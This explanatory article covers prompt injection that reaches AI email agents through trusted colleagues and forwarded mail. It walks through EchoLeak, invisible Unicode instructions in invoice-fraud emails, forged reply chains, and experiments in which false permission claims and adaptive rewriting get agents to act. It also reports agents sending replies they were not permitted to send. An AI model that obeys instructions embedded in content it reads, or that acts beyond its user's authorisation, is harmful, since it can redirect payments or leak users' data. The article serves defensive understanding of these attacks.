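# Transitive prompt injection through trusted correspondents and forwarded content

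## AI agents that read mail, and the instructions hidden in it

Transitive prompt injection is an attack in which a party that an AI agent trusts, such as a colleague or supplier, passes it an attacker's instructions, often without knowing it. The attack is a variant of indirect prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions in a web page, document or email that an agent will read.

An agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, such as sending mail, editing files or making payments. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as a step beyond chatbots that answer one request at a time, because agents plan and then act in real software. A sentence in an email can now cause an agent to move money or delete a file, where it might only have caused an earlier assistant to write a bad summary.

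*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, uses the word "principals" for the parties whose instructions a model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are mostly the user and the business that deploys the model. Everyone else, including a person who merely writes to the user, is a third party, whose interests may count but who has no authority to instruct the model.

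### One stream of text

When a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail, the agent's software fetches the messages and passes them to the model together with the request. A human assistant would see the boss's instruction and the letters as separate things, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) and computes which token is likely to come next.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV against a job's requirements. The candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it. If the model complies, it has treated data as an instruction. Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers could solve it because a database engine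 can keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each stretch of text in a label that gives its source: the developer, the user, the model itself, or a tool such as a mail reader. The model should treat text from a tool as information, not as commands, and developers train models on further rules for instructions that appear in shared documents. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep these sources distinct internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's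 effect. They then tested it on text written like a user's request but labelled as tool output. In three models, the classifier put the probability that this was user text at between 79 and 88 percent, which shows that tone had outweighed the label.

This matters for security because attacks succeed more often when the confusion is greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found a success rate of 2 percent where their measure of confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. That is a correlation, but they also have causal evidence from a related attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning. When they reworded the fake reasoning to make the same argument in a different style, success fell from 61 to 10 percent. They note that a manager's request to transfer funds is routine, while the same request from a stranger could be a catastrophe. The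 risk depends on who is asking, and a model judges that largely by how the request sounds.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model. For example, someone with access to a company's chatbot might try to persuade it to ignore the company's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read while doing a task for someone else, without ever interacting with the system directly.

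The second idea comes from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. They noted that people had until then assumed the user was the one prompting the model, which was no longer true once applications began to fetch web pages and documents on the user's behalf. They compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's program. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4, and on test applications of their own. Text on a web page could steer the assistant reading the page even if a human visitor couldn't see it. Wang and colleagues have since defined such instructions as those that influence an agent beyond the authority granted to the content that holds them. For example, an agent may learn from an invoice that a bill is due, but the invoice has no authority to make the agent pay.

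Greshake and colleagues also classified the ways hostile text could arrive, two of which are directly relevant to trusted parties. An attacker could email the text to a personal assistant program, or trick the user into delivering it, for example by slipping instructions into a snippet that the user copies from a website and pastes into a chat. In the second case, the user is entitled to instruct the model but did not write the instructions. The researchers also foresaw that hostile text could spread as a worm. An assistant that both reads and sends mail could pass it to other people, who would receive it from an address they know.

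### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of a stranger's email making an assistant disclose data is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone can send them mail. Ravia (2025) reports in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that his team at Aim Labs, then Aim Security's research department, could exploit the flaw with a single email from any address.

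The email sat in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot's search then retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the model followed the email's instructions to pick out sensitive material and put it in the address of an image in its reply. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, and that request carried the data to the attacker. The employee clicked on nothing and saw no warning. Microsoft had a filter for this kind of attack, but it let the email through because the email read like a request to its human recipient. Safeguards against outside links and images also failed.

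According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), the flaw was discovered and privately reported to Microsoft in January 2025, repaired in May and publicly announced on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability register of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft assigned that score; the US National Vulnerability Database settled on 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records. Nobody has reported a victim, so EchoLeak is evidence only that data theft of this kind was possible in a widely used product. Aim Labs is an interested party, since it develops protection against such attacks, but Microsoft's repair and high rating leave little doubt that the flaw was real.

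*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of the theft on its own machines. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. In October 2026, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

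How often such attacks succeed depends heavily on the model and on the attacker's effort. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email, written as a bland follow-up about a restructuring, that worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. Newer models generally resist better. OpenClaw is a personal agent that users reach through chat messages. *Prompt injection*, part of its security documentation, cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks, in which success rates ran from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. The same document cites success rates above 80 percent for human attackers who adapt to a particular defence.

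Even a 0.5 percent success rate is a concern, because email is nearly free to send. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would give the attacker about a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^200). Repeats of one email are not independent, so the true figure could be a good deal lower, but an attacker can also vary the email.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for this pattern, the confused deputy, long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had also given the compiler permission to write usage statistics to a system directory, which held the company's billing records too. One customer learned the name of the billing file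 and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler then overwrote the billing records, using its own permission to write to a file the customer had no right to change.

Nobody had broken into anything, and the code that wrote the output was correct. Hardy traced the trouble to the compiler, which "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It was supposed to use the customer's authority for the debugging output and the company's authority for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which authority applied to which. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that someone without those powers can misuse. Hardy's remedy was to make the program present a specific permission with each act. The customer's request would then have depended on the customer's own rights, and would have failed.

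An agent that reads mail fits the description closely, because it holds its user's powers and takes in text from people who have none of them. Ravia draws much the same comparison for EchoLeak, where an email from outside the company reached internal files through Copilot's access. But David C points out that the newer case is harder to fix. Hardy's compiler could be repaired because each of its requests had a definite source that a better design could track, whereas a language model blends its sources as it reads, and he calls it "inherently confusable". He advises assuming that some attacks will work and limiting the damage they can do.

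### Mara, Tom and the new bank details

Mara buys supplies for a small firm. Her assistant, an AI agent, is allowed to read her mail and prepare payments. It fills in the payee, account number and amount, and Mara releases the money. Her colleague Tom deals with the suppliers. Mara relies on him, so she has set up the assistant to do what he asks by email without checking with her first. Tom is a trusted correspondent, someone whose messages the agent treats as reliable or acts on even though he is not its user.

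Tom forwards the assistant a message in which a supplier says it has changed banks and asks for payments to go to a new account. The assistant updates the record, and the next payment it prepares has the right name, the right amount and the new account number. The origin of the message is whoever wrote the supplier's note, and the carrier is Tom's account, which delivered it.

Perhaps the supplier really has changed banks. Companies do. But there are four other explanations:

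- Tom forwards the note in good faith. A fraudster posing as the supplier wrote it, and Tom believed it.
- Someone has stolen Tom's account. The thief sent the message, and Tom knows nothing about it.
- Tom is dishonest. He invented the note, or he is working with the person who did.
- An attacker has compromised a tool or a supplier that Tom relies on. The note may have come from the supplier's real mail system with an intruder inside it, or a program that handles Tom's mail may have changed the account number on the way through.

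In all of these cases, including the innocent one, the assistant could receive the same words from the same address. The cases still need telling apart because a check that exposes one can miss the others. If Mara calls Tom and asks whether he sent the message, she will discover a stolen account. But if Tom was fooled, is dishonest, or has a supplier with an intruder in its mail system, he will say yes because he did send it, and the question won't reveal the problem.

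The usual first defence is a list of approved senders, which works against strangers. Reddy and Gujral observe that EchoLeak fails by design if an assistant never uses mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. OpenClaw's developers also recommend such lists for incoming messages. If Mara approved only Tom and a dozen others, the EchoLeak email would never reach her assistant's model.

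A list of approved senders would let Tom's forwarded message through to the agent in all four cases, because it comes from his genuine account, which Mara put on the list herself. The list contains only account names, not who wrote the text inside a message, who was at Tom's keyboard, what Tom intended or who had access to the supplier's systems. OpenClaw's developers write, "The content itself is a threat surface, not just the sender." They add that the danger remains even if only the owner can message the agent, because the agent still reads web pages, attachments and pasted text that other people wrote.

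Mara also can't count on Tom to catch the problem by reading carefully. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, shows an email that looks like a missed-delivery notice on screen but contains hidden text addressed to an AI assistant. Someone who forwards such an email may pass on instructions they have never seen.

The list of trusted correspondents can even help the attacker. Mara's assistant would have ignored a request for new bank details from an unknown address, but it has been told to act on requests from Tom. Those requests may originate with people who write to Tom, whom Mara never decided to trust.

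## Why trusting someone does not mean trusting what they pass on

When Mara told her assistant to act on Tom's emails, she was probably thinking that Tom is a decent colleague who wouldn't lie to her. But she also treated him as a good judge of the people who write to him and as someone entitled to give orders about payments. People use "trust" to mean all three, and an attacker needs only one of these assumptions to be wrong.

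### Honesty, judgement and authority

Harbison (1997), in *Trusting in Computer Systems*, distinguishes honesty from competence with the example of a finance officer. The officer's employer has known him for years and has no doubts about his honesty. But he drinks, and the employer doesn't trust his department's figures because those sent out after a long lunch sometimes need correcting.

Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, turns the distinction into two rules of inference. Mara trusts Tom's honesty about a claim if, when he makes it, she concludes that he believes it. She trusts his competence if, when he believes it, she concludes that it is true. She needs both steps to conclude from Tom's words that the claim is true. With the forged bank note, the honesty step holds because Tom does believe that the supplier has changed banks, but the competence step fails. Tom may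 know a lot about prices and delivery dates and still be poor at judging whether an email is genuine, which Mara has never had reason to test.

Credibility is how likely a party's statements are to be true. It comes in degrees and depends on the party's honesty and judgement. Authority is the right to have an instruction acted on, and it must be granted by someone entitled to grant it. Tom may be honest and shrewd, but he has no right to decide where the firm's money goes unless someone gave him that right. A purchasing director who is careless with facts can still be entitled to approve an order.

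Christianson also discusses jurisdiction. A party has jurisdiction over a matter when it can make something true by saying it. For example, if the server that allocates encryption keys tells Alice that her key is K, then K is her key. Tom may have jurisdiction over next month's order of printer paper, but he has none over which bank the supplier uses. His email about the bank is a second-hand report, yet the assistant treats it the same way it would treat his order for paper.

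Two 2026 papers on AI agents make the same distinction. In *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, Li and Xia (2026) consider a company that receives a request from another company's agent. The company can verify who sent the request and that nobody altered it, and still not know whether the sender had the right to make it. To establish that, it needs both proof of identity and a delegation that covers the particular action. In *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise separate permission to act from the reliability of information. They add that in a network of agents, one agent's output may become another's instruction. An agent can therefore act on a report as if someone had given it an order.

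### Why trust does not carry down a chain

Suppose Mara trusts Tom, and Tom trusts the supplier. If trust were transitive, as "taller than" is, Mara would have to trust the supplier too. In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, a position paper from a 1996 workshop on security protocols, Christianson and Harbison (1997) argue that it isn't. They object mainly to any account of trust in which Tom could add to the parties Mara trusts without her consent, or even her knowledge. She would then have no way to limit her own risks. They also argue that the supposed proofs of transitivity rest on unattractive logical assumptions.

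Christianson later showed how such a proof goes wrong. The proof runs roughly as follows. Carol tells Alice something. If Bob knew of it, he would believe it, because he trusts Carol. Alice trusts Bob's competence, so she should believe whatever he would believe. Therefore Alice should believe Carol. This argument never relies on Bob being honest, so it would work just as well if he were a liar. The faulty step is Alice's assumption that Carol's words mean the same to Bob as they do to Alice.

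In Christianson's counterexample, Carol holds the spare key to Bob's online account. In an emergency she must either publish the key, so that Bob keeps his access, or destroy it, so that nobody else gets in. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain number. Bob knows this means Carol has destroyed the key, but Alice thinks the number is the real key. Alice is wrong about what Carol's words would lead Bob to believe, but Bob has not betrayed her trust, since he has said nothing to her.

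Prompt injection often depends on a message meaning one thing to the person who forwards it and another to the recipient. If Tom forwards an email with hidden text, like the missed-delivery notice, he may be right that it is harmless to a human reader, but the assistant can't rely on that judgement.

In another of Christianson's examples, Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always looked after his car very well. But Carol is attracted to Bob, and Alice gets worse service. Bob was honest, and his good experience was real. A fraudster can produce the same effect on purpose by dealing fairly with Tom for months before sending the fraudulent message.

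If a forger fools Tom, Mara's firm loses the money. Harbison accepts that danger passes down the chain in this way, but he calls it reliance, not trust. If A relies on B for something, and B relies on C for it, then A relies on C, whether or not A knows that C exists. He thinks that people who say "transitive trust" usually mean either reliance or hidden delegation, where B hands part of a job to C and A never finds out.

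So the dispute is partly about what "trust" means. It still matters for design, because one can rely on someone without running a risk. In Christianson's example, Bob issues a security certificate after Carol has run the tests. The tests are public, so Alice can repeat them to check whether Bob acted correctly, even if she has never heard of Carol. Mara's assistant, by contrast, relies on everyone Tom relies on without checking anything.

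### Discounting a recommendation

An assistant that refused all second-hand information would be useless, so it has to decide how much weight to give such information. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, calls trust "only conditionally transitive". One condition is that the trust at each step concerns the same thing. If Alice trusts Bob as a babysitter and Bob trusts Eric as a mechanic, it doesn't follow that Alice should trust Eric with either job. Jøsang also distinguishes functional trust, which is trust that someone will do a job well, from referral trust, which is trust that they can recommend someone who will. Mara trusts Tom to place sensible orders, which is functional trust, but her assistant treats it as referral trust whenever he forwards something.

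Jøsang's subjective logic is a way of calculating with such judgements. It represents an opinion by three numbers that add up to 1: belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). A fourth number, the base rate (a), is the probability one would assign without any specific evidence. The overall probability is b + a × u, so the base rate determines how much of the uncertainty counts in favour. Jøsang and Bhuiyan (2008), in *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, give this rule for deriving A's opinion of C from B's recommendation:

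- b = b(A,B) × b(B,C)
- d = b(A,B) × d(B,C)
- u = d(A,B) + u(A,B) + b(A,B) × u(B,C)

Here A is Mara, B is Tom and C is the supplier. The term b(A,B) is Mara's belief in Tom as a judge of suppliers, d(A,B) is her disbelief and u(A,B) is her uncertainty. The terms with (B,C) are Tom's opinion of the supplier, and the results on the left are the opinion Mara should derive. The base rate carries over unchanged from Tom's opinion.

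Say Mara's opinion of Tom's judgement is 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty, and Tom's opinion of the supplier is 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Mara's derived opinion of the supplier is then 0.72 belief, 0.04 disbelief and 0.24 uncertainty. All her doubts about Tom have become uncertainty about the supplier. That seems right, because a recommendation from a poor judge is weak evidence, but it isn't evidence that the supplier is crooked.

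*Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) uses a version of trust discounting that weights the recommended opinion by the overall probability that the recommender is trustworthy. At a probability of 1, the recipient accepts the opinion unchanged, and at 0 the recipient discards it. Binary trust, which treats each source as either fully trusted or untrusted, allows only these two values. Tom is on Mara's list, so the assistant applies no discount to the supplier's note.

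Belief falls quickly as the chain gets longer. Suppose Mara's belief in Tom is 0.9, Tom's belief in the supplier's sales manager is 0.8, and the sales manager's belief in a colleague's news about the bank is 0.7, with the rest at each step being uncertainty. Mara's belief in the news is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, which leaves about 0.5 uncertainty. The overall probability that the news is genuine therefore depends heavily on the base rate. It is about 0.75 if half of all such messages are genuine, and about 0.55 if only one in ten is.

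These decimals are aids to reasoning, not measurements. In *Subjective logic operators in trust assessment*, Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues propose different discounting rules. Jøsang and his co-authors concede that the value of long chains is "debatable". Instead of calculating a value, some security systems give combined data the label of its least trusted source.

### Why a probability cannot authorise a payment

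A credibility of 0.5 helps in deciding what to do with a claim. It might justify telling Mara that the supplier may have changed banks, or holding the next payment until someone has called. But it doesn't give Tom permission to change the record, and neither would raising his credibility to 0.99. Even the supplier, which knows where it banks, has no right to direct Mara's assistant.

An agent can be unsure whether someone has authority. It might be 90 percent confident that Mara once allowed Tom to update supplier records. That uncertainty is about what Mara did and doesn't give Tom partial permission, so the sensible response is to look up the permission or ask her. Authority can pass down a chain, but only by delegation. Tom's good opinion of someone isn't enough to authorize them. If Mara lets Tom appoint a deputy, the deputy may act because she allowed it, and only within the limits she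 set.

Even where Tom has the authority, a credible message may not justify the action. Jøsang illustrates this with an old rope hanging from a third-floor window. A person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would take the risk in a real fire, though the rope is equally likely to break in both cases. The decision depends on the consequences of misplaced trust and on the alternatives. For Mara's assistant, a message that is 95 percent likely to be true may be enough to update a supplier's phone number but far from enough to redirect a large payment, especially when a phone call would easily settle the matter.

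### Exposure through a list of trusted people

So far there has been one Tom. A real list of trusted correspondents has many names, and under binary trust an attacker can choose among them. Let p be the chance that an attacker gains control of any one trusted party in a year, and n the number of trusted parties. Each stays safe with probability 1 − p, and all of them stay safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore:

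1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 percent, the chance that at least one account is compromised is about 12 percent for Tom and a dozen others, 18 percent for 20 people and 78 percent for 150. The 1 percent is an illustration, not a measured takeover rate, and the formula assumes that compromises are independent. *Transitive Trust*, a Columbia University lecture slide, equates the security of a network of trust with that of its weakest link. A long list is less secure than that, because even if all 150 accounts were equally well defended, the attacker would still probably get into at least one.

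Real compromises are often correlated because colleagues share a mail provider and an administrator, and one intrusion may expose them all. In the extreme case, either all 150 accounts are compromised together or none are. The chance of at least one compromise in a year then drops from 78 percent to 1 percent, but when it happens the attacker controls every account. The average is 1.5 compromised accounts a year either way. In an intermediate case, each account has a 0.5 percent chance of being compromised on its own, and there is a 0.5 percent chance of an event that compromises them all. The chance of at least one compromise is then about 53 percent.

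Correlation therefore makes bad years rarer but much worse. It also undermines cross-checking, because a second colleague's confirmation is weak evidence if the same intruder controls both accounts. Compromises can also spread, since an intruder who uses Tom's account to deceive his colleagues raises p for all of them.

The formula also leaves out honest mistakes. If each of 20 trusted people corresponds with 50 different outsiders, then 1,000 outsiders could reach Mara's assistant through a single forwarded email, without breaking into anything. Mara can't review that group, because she doesn't know who they are. If her 20 correspondents also have agents that pass messages along automatically, and each agent trusts 20 further people, Mara depends on 420 parties. If each party has a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is above 98 percent.

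Christianson describes the same growth in the systems that distribute encryption keys. A user who wants a stranger's key asks a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for keys. That authority may have to ask another, which asks a third. Anyone who relies on such a hierarchy has to trust every authority in it, which Christianson calls "hopelessly risky".

### When relayed trust works

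People nevertheless rely on relayed trust every day. They choose mechanics on a neighbour's advice and hire strangers on the word of former employers, and it usually goes well. Any theory that condemned all of this would be wrong. Christianson grants that Alice must trust somebody to get anything done online.

People don't usually extend full trust to someone a friend vouches for. *The transitivity of trust*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, considers a close friend who asks to share your secret with a friend they call highly trustworthy. Most people would hesitate. If you put the chance of your friend letting you down at 1 percent, multiplication gives about 2 percent for the friend's friend, but the post suggests that people act as if the risk were higher. This is a plausible but informal observation. *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, a philosophical paper, finds that few communities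 come close to the ideal of mutual and transitive trust, and that those that do tend to be small, starting at about three members.

Relayed trust works best when it is narrow. *Delegation and Agreement Based Certification Policy* recommends following a chain of certificates automatically only when each link covers something very specific. A protocol should enforce those limits where it can, with reliable audit trails and frequent checks where it can't. A neighbour's advice about a mechanic is narrow, and most people find out fairly soon whether the repair worked.

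A recommendation is also more reliable if the recommender has first-hand knowledge. Jøsang holds that people should base referrals on their own experience and not on other referrals, since otherwise opinions can circulate and appear to support one another. Jøsang and colleagues compare this to a jury, where adding jurors doesn't make the verdict more certain because they all heard the same evidence. Similarly, if three colleagues forward Mara the same supplier's note, she still has only one piece of evidence.

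Relayed trust is safer when someone agrees to cover the loss. *A non-transitive trust model for key distribution* applies this idea in a scheme called trust*, in which each party gives a guarantee to the next. Alice then needs to trust only Bob's guarantee, and Bob bears the risk of trusting Carol. Where no one offers a guarantee, people can still reasonably take a stranger's word if the loss would be small or easy to reverse, such as a bad meal at a restaurant the stranger recommended.

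Tom's forwarded note has none of these advantages. Mara's instruction covers anything he sends, he knows only what he read in the email, nobody has promised to cover the loss, and the firm may never recover a payment to a thief. If he called the supplier on a number from an old contract before forwarding anything, Mara would have good reason to believe him about the bank, but she would still have to decide whether he may change the record.

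## Forwarded and quoted text that arrives under a trusted name

The email that brings the note about the new bank account to Mara's assistant contains text from a fraudster, from Tom and from several pieces of software. Much of the evidence of who wrote which part disappears before the email arrives.

### What happens when Tom presses Forward

Suppose the fraudster registers a domain that differs from the supplier's by one letter and writes to Tom from it. *Internet Message Format* (2023), a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines a message as header fields, such as the sender and the date, usually followed by a body. Each mail server that handles the fraudster's message adds to the header, so Tom's copy records the route the message took and, in most systems, the results of the checks his firm's server ran on arrival.

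When Tom forwards the note, his mail program creates "an entirely new message from the forwarder", in the words of the email standard reproduced on SuikaWiki, a Japanese technical wiki. The new header names Tom as the sender. The fraudster's text goes into the body, usually beneath a few lines that give the original sender, date and subject. Those lines look like a header, but they are ordinary text that Tom could edit before sending and anyone could type from scratch. The original message's header, with the route and the check results, normally stays in Tom's mailbox.

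The email that leaves Tom's account might contain:

- a header, which Tom's mail program and the firm's servers wrote
- a sentence from Tom asking the assistant to update the supplier's record
- the lines describing the original message, which Tom's mail program copied
- the note about the bank and a PDF invoice, both by the fraudster
- an older exchange, quoted further down, in which the supplier's director and Mara seem to agree on the change. The fraudster wrote both sides of it.

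A person reading this email can see some of its structure, because mail programs usually indent quoted text or draw a line beside it. An assistant's software may discard that layout when it converts the formatted body to plain text. It may also run attachments through text recognition and add the results to the same passage. Many emails contain both a formatted and a plain version of the body. The sender's software supplies both, so an assistant that reads the plain version may receive words that no human reader sees.

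The security blog Insinuator (2025) found that one email assistant gave its model the date and time, the user's account, any stored memories about the user and, when an email thread was open, information about its content. Robylon, a vendor of AI support agents, warns that customers forward chains containing text by people who were never customers, and that the agent reads all of it to reconstruct the context. In Mara's case, the model receives one passage with Tom's name at the top. Some signs of quotation may survive, such as a line giving a name and date, but a fraudster can type those too.

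### What email authentication can confirm

Mail servers use several standards to detect forged senders. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks the sending server against that list. The check covers the return address that servers use for delivery, which can differ from the sender address the reader sees.

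With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending domain's server cryptographically signs the body and some of the header fields, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a key that the domain's owner has published. A valid signature shows that the owner took responsibility for the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.

A message passes DMARC if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the visible sender address. The IETF's revised standard of May 2026, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, also lets the domain's owner state how receivers should handle messages that fail. DMARC checks the use of a domain name and does not establish who wrote the text in the message.

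Automatic relays can cause messages to fail these checks. A mailing list forwards messages from a server that isn't on the original domain's SPF list, and if it adds a footer, it breaks the DKIM signature. ARC (Authenticated Received Chain) lets the relay record and sign the results of the checks it ran when the message arrived. The next server can then accept the message if it trusts the relay.

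Tom's forwarded email passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC because it came from his firm's server. But the firm's DKIM signature also covers the fraudster's words, since they are part of the body. ARC doesn't help, because Tom's mail program created a new message instead of relaying the old one. The fraudster's original may also have passed every check when it reached Tom, since anyone can publish SPF and DKIM records for a domain they own. The phishing email that Barracuda analysed in October 2026 had similar advantages. Mascellino reports that it came from a public-sector domain, carried a trusted spam score and gave the same mailbox as sender and recipient, so it looked like internal mail.

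If Tom forwarded the note as an attachment, it would usually keep its full header, and the assistant's software might still be able to verify the original signature. The software could then compare the domain with the supplier's usual one and detect the changed letter. These checks would not show who at that domain wrote the note, or whether the older exchange quoted in it ever took place.

### Invented conversations and invisible text

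Fraudsters already use invented email exchanges on a large scale. Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails between 3 and 5 August 2026 that asked accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. Each posed as a message from an executive of the target company. It was followed by a fake invoice from the software company ServiceNow, then two "forwarded" emails in which the executive and ServiceNow's president seemed to discuss the purchase. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had broken into the companies concerned.

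The fake was recognizable because the quoted messages lacked header details that real forwarded emails contain. They were also flush with the left margin, where a mail program would normally have set them apart. An assistant that receives only plain text can't see this second clue.

In October 2026, a similar fraud included a message for AI agents. Sublime Security, an email security company, observed the campaign on 22 October, and Halsey, Murphy and Pargman reported it four days later in the company's *Attack spotlight* series. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails sent mainly to financial controllers. They posed as messages from the target company's founders or chief executive and contained invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a real cybersecurity company. The emails included a fake reply chain, which suggested that the matter was already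 under discussion, and offered a 10 percent discount that was about to expire.

The human reader saw nothing else, but the body also held an instruction that the attackers had hidden by styling it to be invisible and writing it in characters that mail programs don't display. It told an agent to forward the email and its invoice, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target company. Trent points out that this one routine step could put the invoice in a payment queue or in front of someone who expects such messages. If the agent sent it from the controller's mailbox, the accounts team would receive a stranger's invoice from a senior colleague they trust.

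Sublime tried the email on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some flagged the attack and recommended reporting the message. Trent mentions no company where an agent followed the hidden instructions, so the campaign is evidence that criminals are trying this method, but not that it works.

The invisible characters, called Unicode tag characters, have legitimate uses, such as encoding the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. Microsoft (2026) describes a search for hidden AI instructions in email that instead found finance-themed phishing, in which attackers used the characters to get past filters. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote in June that almost all the prompt injections Sublime had seen in real email were meant to make AI security tools pass a message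 as harmless. Instructions aimed at a working assistant were still unusual in October.

Trent and Barracuda both recommend stripping hidden characters before a model reads an email. This would have deleted the October instruction but not the invented reply chain, which was visible.

At Forcepoint, another security company, Gibney tested hidden text on a single unprotected email summariser in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 follow-up, Gibney's team changed a summary using only forged content in an email thread. The attack used neither hidden text nor anything phrased as a command, so a filter that looks for either would have missed it.

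### Claims of permission

A false statement in a summary can mislead the user, and an agent can act on a false claim that the user has approved something. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent needs to know whether the department head really did approve the refund, and looking for instructions hidden in the data won't settle that.

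They take their framework from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, information flows appropriately when the flow fits the norms of its setting. A doctor may send test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the idea from disclosing information to taking actions, and judge a request by five parameters:

- The sender is whoever originated the request. For the bank note that is the fraudster, though Tom's name is on the email.
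- The receiver is whoever gets the result of the action, here the holder of the new account.
- The subject is the party whose data or interests are at stake. That includes the real supplier, which would go unpaid.
- The information type is the kind of data or action involved, here a change of payment details.
- The transmission principle is the authority under which the action is allowed, here whatever Mara told the assistant about Tom's requests.

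Many attacks supply a false value for one of these parameters which, if it were true, would make the action appropriate.

To test this, they built 4,200 pairs of business emails, with only one clause differing within each pair. One version included a claim that the user's assistant already had permission to reply, for example under a company policy. The other had a neutral request instead, such as a note that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contained the usual vocabulary of prompt injection.

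Two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, then scored all 8,400 emails. The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen email with the false claim a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Prompt Guard got 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 got 0.59. The test is hard for detectors built to spot injection phrases. Any detector that reads only the email is also limited, because whether a claim of permission is false depends on what the user actually said.

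Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian next gave the emails to two agents that could send mail. The user had asked for replies in half the trials and only for something like a summary in the rest, where the agent should have sent nothing. One agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and the other on SecAlign, a version of it further trained to resist prompt injection. The table shows how often each sent an email.

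| Model | Not permitted, neutral email | Not permitted, false claim | Permitted, neutral email | Permitted, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim made little difference, adding only 3 to 4 percentage points. Both agents often replied without permission when an email merely invited a reply, which was the larger failure. The safety-trained model did worse, perhaps because its training had targeted the wording of typical attacks. The agents' instructions also increased the risk, because they told the agents to send mail directly when appropriate and ruled out the safer option of asking the user first.

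The extra training also made the model worse at reporting attacks. The researchers took 4,300 attacks from *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), a public contest to trick an email assistant, and told both models to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent any mail, but Llama flagged 89.8 percent of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6 percent. A user might well prefer an assistant that reports an attack to one that silently ignores it.

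### A forged quotation from the user

Stronger models resisted these fixed emails. Only 0.67 percent (one in a sample of 150) succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then let another copy of the model rewrite the emails. The attacker knew the assistant's standing instructions, and after each failure a judge explained how the assistant had interpreted the claim of permission. With three series of up to 15 attempts allowed per scenario, the success rate rose to 96.7 percent.

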